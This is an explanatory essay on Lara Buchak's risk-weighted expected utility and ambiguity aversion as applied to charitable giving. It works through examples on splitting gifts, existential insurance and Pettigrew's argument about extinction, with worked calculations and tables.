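# Lara Buchak on risk, ambiguity and charitable giving

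## Choosing where to give when the results are uncertain

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) asks how a donor who wants only to do the most good should choose when the results of a gift are uncertain. She imagines someone with 200 dollars to donate. The local food bank will almost certainly turn the money into fewer hungry people. A charity that hands out earthquake kits will do much more good than the food bank if a major earthquake comes, and much less if none does. In her example, the chance of a major earthquake in the next fifty years is 30%. A highly experimental start-up may reduce poverty or may fail, and nobody can confidently say how likely either is. Governments and aid agencies face the same kind of choice with larger sums.

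Buchak, who now teaches at Princeton, is best known for *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which argues that the standard theory of rational choice is too strict about risk. She applied that argument to charity in the first Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture, given in Oxford on 23 May 2019 and hosted and transcribed by the Global Priorities Institute (2019). The institute released a version as a working paper, Buchak (2022), and the journal *Utilitas* published it the following year. She concludes that attitudes to risk and ambiguity can give a donor reason to split her gifts, and can change how reliable aid compares with attempts to change small probabilities of enormous outcomes. Both conclusions depend on some decision theory, which she explains using the example of a trip to the beach.

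### Two ways to add up a gamble

Decision theorists describe an act by what it leads to in each way the world might be, and give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. Suppose that a day at the beach has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, and that the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected utility of going is the average of the three values, each weighted by its probability:

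(0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4

According to the standard theory, a rational person picks whichever act has the highest such average.

The same 4 comes out if one adds up the levels of utility that the trip might reach. The beachgoer is certain of at least 2. She has a 0.8 chance (warm or hot) of at least 1 more, and a 0.4 chance (hot) of another 3 on top of that:

2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4

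Nothing has changed except the bookkeeping, but the second version makes it easier to see what the standard theory assumes. It requires a 0.8 chance of an improvement to count for exactly 0.8 of that improvement, for everybody. Buchak denies that rationality requires this. Someone who cares a lot about how things go if they go badly, and less about how they go if they go well, might give the 0.8 chance a weight of 0.64 and the 0.4 chance a weight of 0.16. For that person the trip is worth less:

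2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12

The weights here are the squares of the probabilities. In general, Buchak passes the probability of doing at least so well through a risk function r, which takes probabilities to weights. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting something at least as good as xᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the gamble is then:

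REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. With a convex r, such as p², the less likely an improvement is, the smaller its weight is relative to its probability, so worse outcomes get extra weight. Buchak calls a person with a convex r risk-avoidant. A concave r has the opposite effect, and she calls a person with one risk-inclined. Mixtures are also possible. For example, somebody might give extra weight to both nearly certain and very unlikely improvements, and less to those in between.

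Buchak's case for this third ingredient, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. Utilities measure how much a person values each end, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to bring it about. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to secure something decent or try for something excellent. Buchak thinks this is a disagreement about strategy, which the utilities and probabilities don't settle. The standard theory settles it by requiring everyone to choose the act with the highest average utility, and she asks what justifies that requirement.

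Buchak can still criticise some people's attitudes to risk. In the lecture she distinguished rational attitudes, which need only be consistent, from reasonable ones, and described the risk function as a trade-off between prudence and venturesomeness. Someone who never crosses the street for fear of cars is too prudent, and someone who jumps from a plane with a homemade parachute is too venturesome.

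### Why this differs from the diminishing value of money

Economists have a much older explanation of caution. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each noticed in the eighteenth century that the more money people have, the less satisfaction additional money brings them. If the second 50 dollars matters less to someone than the first, a sure 50 dollars has a higher expected utility than a coin flip between nothing and 100. On the standard theory, this is the only way to be rationally risk-averse, meaning to prefer less spread-out prospects with the same average.

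In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes Alice and Bob, who both take the sure 50 dollars. Alice needs exactly that much for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. The standard theory has to describe Bob as if he were like Alice. REU instead represents Alice's reason in the utility function and Bob's in the risk function.

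An expected utility maximiser can be risk-averse about money but not about utility, because she is indifferent between any two gambles with the same average utility. A risk-avoidant person prefers the one whose outcomes are less spread out. This difference matters a great deal for charity, where the good itself is at stake. A donor who thinks that each further unit of good counts as much as the last may still, on Buchak's theory, prefer a sure 50 units to an even chance of 25 or 75.

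Explaining risk aversion by the utility function alone also raises a problem. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down a coin flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a coin flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum. Many people would refuse the first bet, but almost everyone would accept the second if the possible gain were large enough.

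### The Allais choices and the sure-thing principle

The best-known case against expected utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It consists of two separate choices, one between L1 and L2 and the other between L3 and L4. One can picture each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | 89 tickets pay | 10 tickets pay | 1 ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
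| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since both will probably pay nothing and L1 offers a far bigger prize at nearly the same odds. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 guarantees a million and L3 might leave them with nothing.

Under expected utility theory, no assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences. Preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m). Preferring L4 to L3 means, once the shared 89 tickets are removed, that the same quantity is less than 0.11 × u($1m). REU can accommodate both preferences. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, uses r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. L1 is then worth 0.02 and L2 0.0121, while L4 is worth 1 and L3 0.9901.

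On the orthodox view, people who choose this way are mistaken because they violate the sure-thing principle. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if two acts have the same results outside some event, a preference between them should depend only on their results within it. In the table, L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on the 89 tickets, and so do L3 and L4. On the other eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should therefore prefer L3 to L4. It does seem odd that the 89 tickets could affect the choice when they pay the same either way.

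Buchak answers that those tickets make a difference to the gamble as a whole. When they pay nothing, both options have a worst case of nothing. When they pay a million, only one option has a worst case of a million, and a person may reasonably care about that. She denies that the sure-thing principle is self-evident. Briggs (2015) explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality* that Buchak also shows that REU respects weaker principles that are harder to doubt, such as never preferring an act that turns out worse in every possible state of the world.

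There is some evidence that people who make the Allais choices reason as Buchak describes. In *Replies to Commentators* she cites two experiments by MacCrimmon from 1968, in which participants made the choices and then picked which of two prepared justifications they found more logical. About 40% made the Allais choices in each experiment, but 80% in the first and 50% in the second preferred the Allais reasoning. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends expected utility, suspects that the choices come instead from an irrational tendency to overvalue losses. A small 2003 study by Oliver, which used health outcomes, suggests that each explanation is true of some people. Only seven participants gave reasons for both of their Allais choices, so we can't infer much from it about how common each explanation is.

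I think the more troubling objections to REU concern realistic decisions. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that a million dollars is really a gamble over the lives one might lead with it, and REU's weights can be assigned only once the final outcomes are specified. When they replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ recovered the Allais choices only if the curves were implausibly narrow. Buchak replied that lopsided curves do better, and that people who answer a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. In *No escape from Allais* (2019), Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both replies. The second reply seems enough to save the Allais case as an illustration of a kind of reasoning. But a real donor would still have to fill in just as much detail, and Buchak accepts that users of REU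 need to know more before they decide.

Briggs raises a different objection, about choices made in sequence. A risk-avoidant person can prefer A to B now while knowing she will prefer B to A once she learns whether some event has happened, whatever the answer. A bookmaker could charge her to switch or to stay ignorant. Buchak answers that someone who makes a plan and sticks to it can't be exploited like this. Someone who only foresees her change of mind may still pay to avoid the news, but on Buchak's account she isn't passing up anything better, because she couldn't have refused to pay and then chosen A anyway. Briggs still counts this as a disadvantage of the theory, to be weighed against its success with cases like Allais's.

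### When the probabilities themselves are unclear

The experimental start-up also raises the problem of what Buchak calls ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. People seem to favour bets whose odds they know.

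Back at the beach, suppose that two forecasts disagree. One gives cold, warm and hot weather probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which makes the expected utility of the trip 4.7. The other gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which makes it 3.3. The beachgoer takes both seriously, along with everything in between, and sees no good reason just to average them. The rule that Buchak uses, α-maximin, values the trip at α times its highest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its lowest. With α = 0.25:

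(0.25 × 4.7) + (0.75 × 3.3) = 3.65

An α below 0.5 gives more weight to the pessimistic forecast and makes a person ambiguity-averse, while an α above 0.5 makes her ambiguity-seeking. Buchak picks this rule because it is the one philosophers know best, and she doesn't claim that it is the best rule for such cases.

Attitudes to risk concern how much an outcome of known probability should count, and attitudes to ambiguity concern what to do when the probability isn't known. The two are independent, so a person can combine them in any way. Someone applying both calculates the REU under each probability distribution, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest. With r(p) = p², the beach trip has an REU of 3.89 on the sunnier forecast and 2.61 on the gloomier one, and weighting them with α = 0.25 gives 2.93. This is more than a quarter below the trip's original value of 4, although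 the weather is no worse on average.

### From preferences to moral value

These theories were developed to describe one person's preferences, but a donor wants to know which gift is morally better. Buchak thinks the same mathematics applies, because both questions concern how the value of a gamble depends on the values of its possible outcomes. She offers two ways to adapt it. The first assumes that we already know how good each outcome is and uses that measure of goodness as the donor's utility function. The second starts from the preferences of a perfectly moral decision-maker and defines moral value as the utility function that represents those preferences. In both cases, "utility" means moral value, and the risk function and α express attitudes to gambles over the good. Whether a donor may be risk-avoidant about other people's good is a separate dispute.

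Neither route requires moral value to be the sum of individual welfare, so someone who gives priority to the worse off, or who cares about equality, can use the same framework. Buchak sets aside the possibility that a gamble's value depends on how its risks are distributed among people as well as on how large they are. If it did, the same outcome could have different moral values in different gambles.

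## Buchak on splitting gifts and on reliable versus speculative causes

The formulas apply directly to a donor with 200 dollars once moral value replaces utility. She can give it all to charity A, all to charity B, or 100 dollars to each. At either charity, the first and second 100 dollars each do 2 units of good if the charity's approach succeeds and 1 unit if it doesn't. Buchak starts with a "flat" status quo, meaning that there is no risk or ambiguity in how the world will go without the gift. In this example, the status quo has a value of 0 and each charity has an even chance of success.

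Giving everything to one charity then produces either 2 or 4 units, an average of 3. Splitting also averages 3, regardless of how the two charities' successes are related, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the two options. If one charity had slightly better odds, she would give it everything. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees that expected utility favours a single charity in simple cases. The answer can change if a charity runs out of good uses for money, or if one charity's work affects another's, as when one diagnoses a disease and the other treats it.

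A risk-avoidant donor has a further reason to split. With the risk function r(p) = p², the options score as follows:

- Everything to one charity: 2 + (0.25 × 2) = 2.5
- Split, if the successes are independent: 2 + (0.5625 × 1) + (0.0625 × 1) = 2.625
- Split, if exactly one charity will succeed: 3

Splitting a gift between two charities makes a middling result more likely and the extremes less likely. If the charities were bound to succeed or fail together, splitting would make no difference. Buchak thinks that many pairs are closer to the opposite case, where one succeeds when the other fails. For example, two research programmes on Alzheimer's disease may rest on rival theories of its cause. Or one charity may lengthen lives while another improves them, and the donor is unsure which matters more.

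The charities needn't be equally good, either. Suppose 100 dollars produces only 1.8 units at B when B succeeds. Splitting then averages 2.9, but if the successes are independent, its risk-weighted value is 2.55, which is still more than 2.5.

Ambiguity aversion favours splitting only when, in Buchak's terms, the charities' probabilities of success constrain each other, so that a gift to B insures against the possibility that A's odds are poor. Suppose the donor knows only that each charity's chance of success lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and she applies α-maximin with α = 0.25. Giving everything to A has an expected utility between 2.5 and 3.5, which she values at 2.75. If both chances could be low together or high together, splitting has the same range and the same value. But if the two chances must add up to 1, perhaps because the charities rely on opposing scientific models, splitting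 has an expected utility of exactly 3, so she prefers to split.

### When the world is already uncertain

Real donors don't face a flat status quo, and Buchak describes three situations in which a risk-avoidant donor might do better not to split.

A charity can insure against a risk the world already faces. Suppose there is an even chance that a disease is present, which would reduce the good in the world by 3 units. Charity A's vitamins help only if the disease is present, while B's may or may not improve the lives of healthy people. Giving everything to A leaves the world at 1 with the disease and 2 without it, for a risk-weighted value of 1.25. Splitting the money between A and B gives a risk-weighted value of 0.875, although the average is 1.5 either way.

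A risk-avoidant donor's choice can also depend on what other donors give. If they are giving at least 200 dollars more to A than to B, she will give everything to B, because that brings the two totals closest together.

The remaining exception is more technical and poses a broader threat to the case for splitting. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. REU always ranks the dominant option higher, however risk-avoidant the donor is. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proves that enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected utility stochastically dominant, even if it looks riskier when considered alone.

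Tarsney's example is a gamble that saves two lives or causes one death, with even odds. A very cautious person might prefer to do nothing. Suppose, however, that she cares about the total value of the world and has little idea what that total is. For any given level, a successful gamble raises the total to that level if it would otherwise have fallen short by up to 2. A failed gamble lowers the total below that level if it would otherwise have exceeded it by less than 1. When the possible totals are spread widely enough, the first event is about twice as likely as the second. This is true at every level, so the gamble dominates doing nothing. The argument requires that the total without the gamble be independent of the gamble's outcome, and that the probabilities of extreme totals decrease no faster than exponentially.

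The uncertainty doesn't have to be enormous. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% confident that the background total lies within a range worth 1,000 lives. She can take an option that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. This option has a higher expected utility than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and dominates it if p is above roughly 0.2523. If a unit of good is one life, Tarsney's theorem implies that, with the same background, giving everything to A also dominates splitting between A and the slightly worse charity B, which reverses the earlier verdict. Dominance is much harder to get when an option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of a vast gain.

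If the charities are exactly equal on average, neither option can dominate, and the risk-avoidant donor still prefers to split. But exact ties must be rare. Buchak replies that a donor who focuses on one issue or place faces less background uncertainty, and that gifts large enough to outweigh that uncertainty, such as everyone's donations combined, should still be split. The point about large sums seems right. The point about narrowing the focus is less convincing for a donor who wants to do the most good overall, since she has no obvious reason to ignore what happens elsewhere.

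### Bed nets, insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak then compares three types of programme. A steady increase programme adds a small, nearly certain benefit. Her examples are the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in need. Existential insurance lowers a small probability of a massively bad event, as campaigns against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions might do. An existential lottery ticket raises a small probability of a massively good event. Her example is SpaceX's plans to colonise Mars.

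In her model, the bad event has utility −100, the good event has utility 100, and utility is 0 if neither happens. The insurance cuts the probability of the bad event by 0.01, and the lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by 0.01. The steady increase programme adds slightly more than 1 unit if neither event happens. Each programme therefore adds exactly 1 unit of expected utility.

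Buchak does not specify the starting probabilities or the risk function. The table below illustrates her model with a 0.02 chance of each event, r(p) = p² for risk-avoidance and α = 0.25 for ambiguity aversion. It shows how much each programme adds to the value of the status quo.

| Programme | Expected utility | Risk-avoidant | Ambiguity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.97 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
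| Steady increase | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Risk-avoidance alone nearly doubles the value of insurance. The insurance raises the probability of escaping the bad event from 0.98 to 0.99, and squaring these probabilities increases the difference from 0.01 to 0.0197. The lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event from 0.02 to 0.03, and squaring reduces that difference to 0.0005. A risk-inclined donor ranks the options in the opposite order. With r(p) = √p, the lottery ticket adds 3.18, the steady increase programme 0.88 and the insurance 0.50.

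For the ambiguity column, suppose the donor doesn't know how much the insurance or the lottery ticket would change the odds. The change might be anything from 0 to 0.02, so the gain in expected utility might be anything from 0 to 2. With α = 0.25, she values it at 0.5. Since α-maximin works with expected utilities, this value is the same whether the ambiguity concerns a catastrophe or a triumph.

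Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion have opposite effects on how a donor values the insurance, and here they almost cancel out when she has both. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.26 lifts the insurance from 0.99 to 1.03, which puts it ahead of the steady increase programme. Knowing that a donor dislikes both risk and ambiguity therefore does not tell us whether she should buy bed nets or try to prevent a nuclear war, though it does tell us that she should rank the lottery ticket last if the programmes are equally good on average.

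Buchak points out that when expected utilities are equal, a risk-avoidant donor prefers insurance and a risk-inclined donor prefers the lottery ticket. This is surprising because one might expect a cautious donor to choose the steady increase programme, which is almost certain to help. That programme ranks above both of the others only if the donor is ambiguity-averse, and not always then.

One exception is someone who cares only about the worst case, who would prefer a programme that improves every outcome slightly, including the worst, to insurance that leaves some chance of catastrophe. Buchak jokingly puts this reasoning as "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!" Her point also assumes that the donor is risk-avoidant or risk-inclined across the whole range of probabilities. A mixed risk function that gives little weight to changes near 0 and near 1, such as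 r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, would favour the steady increase programme even without ambiguity. The programme adds 1.04 under that function, compared with 0.09 for the insurance and 0.15 for the lottery ticket.

Buchak is careful about applying these results to actual charities, which are unlikely to be equally good on average. When they aren't, her rankings show only which way a donor's attitudes should move the donor away from the option with the highest expected utility. Bed nets may also have indirect effects that make their benefits less certain than the model assumes. Whether an event counts as massively worse than the status quo depends on one's theory of the good. The status quo already includes people who live in poverty or die early, so a donor has to decide how a catastrophe compares with the total of that suffering.

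### Why donors still cite risk for choosing the sure thing

Many donors say they prefer global health to preventing extinction because they don't like risk. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *On the desire to make a difference*, though their evidence about what donors say is anecdotal. They describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most expected good, but the chance that her money would make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. They also describe Mustafa, who is choosing between two health charities and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. He thinks one is slightly better in expectation, but splitting his gift between them might cut his risk of achieving nothing to 25%.

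Both donors worry about how much good their own gift will do. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion, and distinguish it from aversion to risk in how well the world goes. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* also separates the two, describing difference-making risk aversion as a dislike of one's actions doing no good or causing harm, and the other kind as a wish to avoid the worst states of the world.

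In Buchak's model, the insurance is worth 1.97 to the risk-avoidant donor when she considers it as a contribution to the world, but only 0.01 when she considers the difference she makes. Her risk function is the same in both cases, but in the second she applies it to the good her own gift does, which is a 1% chance of 100 units and a 99% chance of nothing. Valued the same way, the steady increase programme is worth 0.96.

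Greaves and colleagues argue that Evie and Mustafa can justify their preferences by risk aversion only if it is the difference-making kind. This agrees with what Buchak found about causes. Her results on splitting are slightly less strict, because splitting large collective gifts can be justified even if donors don't care who makes the difference. But she also points out that a donor who cares about the difference they make is in effect assuming a flat status quo. Her simplest case for splitting therefore applies to that donor, even when the actual status quo is far from flat.

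### The trouble with minimising one's own risk

According to Greaves and colleagues, a benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. They argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with this, and their main example involves a coin flip. Here is a version with a specific number in place of their variable:

| Option | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails |
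|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that without a gift, the value of the world would be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Gift A adds 10 either way, while gift B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A therefore gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 21, so B stochastically dominates A. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p² who considers only the difference she makes values A's contribution at 10 and B's at 5.25, so she chooses A. If she applies the same function to the value of the world, she gets 12.5 for A and 12.75 for B. If she wants the world to go well, she is mistaken to treat heads under B as a failure, since things were fine anyway.

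A further problem arises when several people choose this way. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each pick either a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing, say, half a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none with equal probability. The risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so exactly one of them would succeed. With r(p) = p², each man values his safe project at 1.5 and his risky one at 1. They both choose the safe projects and together do the equivalent of saving three lives, although the two risky projects together would have saved four for certain.

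Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat of goodness. It isn't quite self-defeat, because whichever man saved nobody would still wish, by his own standard, that he had played safe. They concede that ordinary benevolent people can also get a worse result than they could have had, if they hold false beliefs about each other, fail to coordinate or disagree about the odds. But Rio and Renzo know and agree on everything relevant, so only their preferences can explain the worse result. The two could avoid the problem by being averse to risk in the difference they make together. But it would then be hard to explain why the group should include only them and not everyone, and a donor who counts everyone's contributions is close to caring about the world as a whole.

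Ambiguity aversion can lead to the same kind of collective defeat, and Buchak's ranking also depends on whether donors evaluate their own contribution or the world as a whole. Her model treats the probability of the bad event without the gift as known. Greaves and colleagues observe that the actual risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous. They see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce the risk increases the overall ambiguity, and it might decrease it. If the probability of the bad event is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, and the insurance halves it wherever it falls in that range, then with α = 0.25 the insurance adds 1.25 to the value of the world, more than the 1 unit from the steady increase programme. A donor who looks only at her own contribution sees a gain of between 0.5 and 1.5 and values it at 0.75. So ambiguity aversion supports the near-certain benefit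 much less reliably than Buchak's simple case suggests.

These problems don't make it wrong to talk about making a difference, since a donor who simply maximises the expected difference she makes avoids them. In a talk also titled *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves framed the message as a warning to be careful with such language.

Greaves and colleagues also allow that difference-making risk aversion might instead serve the wish for a meaningful life. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who gives the same amount to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. They doubt that this risk aversion can help people who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since being benevolent seems more meaningful than following preferences that work against it, but they don't say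 that caring about making a difference in this way is always wrong. Buchak's donor, who wants only to do the most good, can't appeal to the wish for meaning.

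## Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion counts against preventing extinction

In Buchak's model, risk-avoidance makes a donor value existential insurance more. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, applies the same rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), to human extinction in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) and reaches the opposite conclusion. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to secure and improve the long-run future, and they usually argue that preventing extinction has far more expected value than the alternatives. Pettigrew accepts their view of what is good but replaces expected utility with REU. Under REU, a moderately risk-avoidant donor should not pay to prevent extinction, and should even prefer hastening it to doing nothing.

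Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this argument. He presents it as a challenge to the longtermist's argument, hopes nobody will redirect their giving because of it, and says he doesn't know what to conclude. He is just as agnostic in the version *The Monist* later published, Pettigrew (2024). His second argument extends the verdict to donors who aren't risk-avoidant themselves, but it depends on whose attitude to risk a donor should use.

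### Four possible futures

Pettigrew models four ways the future might go. One unit of utility is a year of human life at the extraordinary level of pleasure people enjoy in the best future, and nonexistence counts as zero.

| Future | Utility | Probability without a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all flourishing | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
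| Middling: long but mediocre, or shorter and happier | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as many people for as long, nearly all suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the first and last utilities are equal in size and opposite in sign. He also accepts longtermists' optimism, which they base on the enormous improvement in human lives over the past thousand years, and so makes the happy future a hundred times more likely than the miserable one.

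A gift to prevent extinction lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three futures share the freed probability in proportion to how likely they already were. The gift therefore makes the happy future slightly more likely, but also the miserable one. A gift to an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity has the opposite effect.

Under expected utility, the gift to prevent extinction is worth about a billion units. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which adds about 7,000 years of life at an ordinary level of happiness. But if the donor's risk function is r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is far less than its probability. The miserable future gets a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1.5 times its probability. Although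 the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

The next table shows how much the gift adds through each future, in millions of units. The change in the extinction outcome is too small to show.

| Future made more likely | Expected utility | With r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | +1 | +1.5 |
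| Long and miserable | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

Hastening extinction by the same amount has the opposite effect, adding 8.9 million units. Saving the children also beats preventing extinction, because saving them has positive value and preventing extinction has negative value. Pettigrew calls this degree of risk-avoidance moderate. A donor with it values a 50% chance of 100 units at about 35 units, and a 10% chance at about 3.

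### How far the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests the model by changing its assumptions. He set the probability of extinction this century at one in a hundred, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at one in fifty when Pettigrew wrote. If r(p) = pᵏ and k is at least 1.5, hastening extinction still ranks above preventing it, whatever that probability is. The ranking also stays the same when he changes how much a gift can shift the odds.

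Some algebra shows why. Let h be the probability of the happy future and m the probability of the miserable one. Preventing extinction raises both by the same small proportion. This increases the happy future's weight in proportion to hᵏ and, provided m is small, the miserable future's weight in proportion to m. If we ignore the middling future, prevention does more harm than good when hᵏ is less than m, because the happy and miserable futures are equally far from zero. This condition does not include the probability of extinction or the size of the shift. With Pettigrew's numbers, it holds when k is above 1.4. Including the middling future raises that threshold to about 1.41.

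The result is much less secure if h and m change, and Pettigrew doesn't vary these starting values separately. If the miserable future has a probability of one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, preventing extinction comes out ahead with k at 1.5, 2 or 3, because the gain from the middling future alone outweighs the added risk of misery. If the happy future is still a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, but their probabilities are 10% and 0.1%, prevention loses only if k is above about 3. A donor that cautious would value an even chance of 100 units at less than 12.5. So a longtermist can accept REU and a fair amount of risk-avoidance, and still reject Pettigrew's conclusion by being more hopeful about the happy future than he is.

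Few people would claim to know these probabilities precisely, and ambiguity doesn't necessarily help either side. If prevention ranks below doing nothing on every probability distribution that a donor takes seriously, it also ranks lower under α-maximin. But if a donor considers both one in 10 million and one in a billion reasonable estimates of the probability of the miserable future, prevention ranks below doing nothing on one estimate and not on the other.

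Pettigrew also considers other views of what makes a future good. Counting animals or artificial minds changes nothing if it multiplies every utility by the same factor, and it strengthens his result if the extra minds would exist only in the long futures. Art, science and other achievements could help the longtermist, because they might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With k = 1.5, he finds that preventing extinction is the better option if such goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, and with k = 1.6 the factor has to be more than 8.

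One could also hold that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, however they live. This would improve both long futures and might reverse the ranking. Pettigrew replies that we value such beings for what they can do, such as loving each other or making art, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. He gives a similar answer to people who appeal to our preference for humanity to continue, or to what we owe past generations who worked for posterity. He thinks most people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance.

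Pettigrew's last test concerns programmes that improve the future as well as securing it. He supposes that the gift also makes the middling future n times more likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future 2n times more likely. To keep the comparison fair, he assumes that the charity that hastens extinction spends its money on the same improvements. With k = 1.5, prevention ranks above hastening almost as soon as n starts to rise. With k = 1.7, it does so only when n is nearly 5, and with k = 2, hastening still ranks higher at n = 9. He acknowledges that his result isn't robust here, because a small difference in risk-avoidance can change which charity ranks higher.

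### Whether extinction is the worst outcome

Buchak and Pettigrew use the same rule, but their models have different worst outcomes. In Buchak's model, insurance makes the worst outcome less likely. Pettigrew gives extinction a value close to zero and the miserable future a far lower one, so preventing extinction makes a nearly neutral outcome less likely and the worst outcome more likely.

If we remove the miserable future from Pettigrew's model and give its probability to the middling one, extinction becomes the worst outcome. Prevention then moves probability only from worse outcomes to better ones, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing and has a higher REU however risk-avoidant the donor is.

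Even so, the gift is worth only about 6.3 million units with r(p) = p^1.5, compared with a billion under expected utility. Another difference between the models is that in Pettigrew's, almost all the expected value of prevention comes from a 1-in-100,000 chance of a wonderful future, so prevention resembles one of Buchak's existential lottery tickets. It resembles insurance only if survival would probably lead to a good future. For example, if the only possibilities were the happy future, with a 90% chance, and extinction, with a 10% chance, the same donor would value prevention 42% more than an expected utility maximiser would. Whether risk-avoidance makes prevention more attractive therefore depends on what we expect to happen if humanity survives, as well as on what the worst outcome is.

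Pettigrew's argument complicates Greaves and colleagues' claim that only difference-making risk aversion can justify choosing poverty relief over reducing existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill also argue, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), that the case for longtermism holds under plausible forms of risk aversion.

But Pettigrew's donor cares only about how well the world goes, and she still prefers saving the children, because humanity's survival might turn out terribly. To show that ordinary risk aversion never favours poverty relief, one would have to show that the long miserable future is too unlikely, or not bad enough, to produce this preference.

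### Rethink Priorities' comparison of real causes

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy applied REU to a wider set of causes. Her model has eight possible states of the world, which depend on whether farmed hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether farmed shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. She compares two kinds of project on existential risk. One has more expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, while the other is safer and more modest.

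The table shows some of her results for projects whose effects on existential risk last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The scores are powers of ten per $1,000 spent, so a 4 means at least 10,000 units of value. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Programme | Expected value | REU | REU with strong ambiguity aversion |
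|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier project | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| Existential risk, safer project | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

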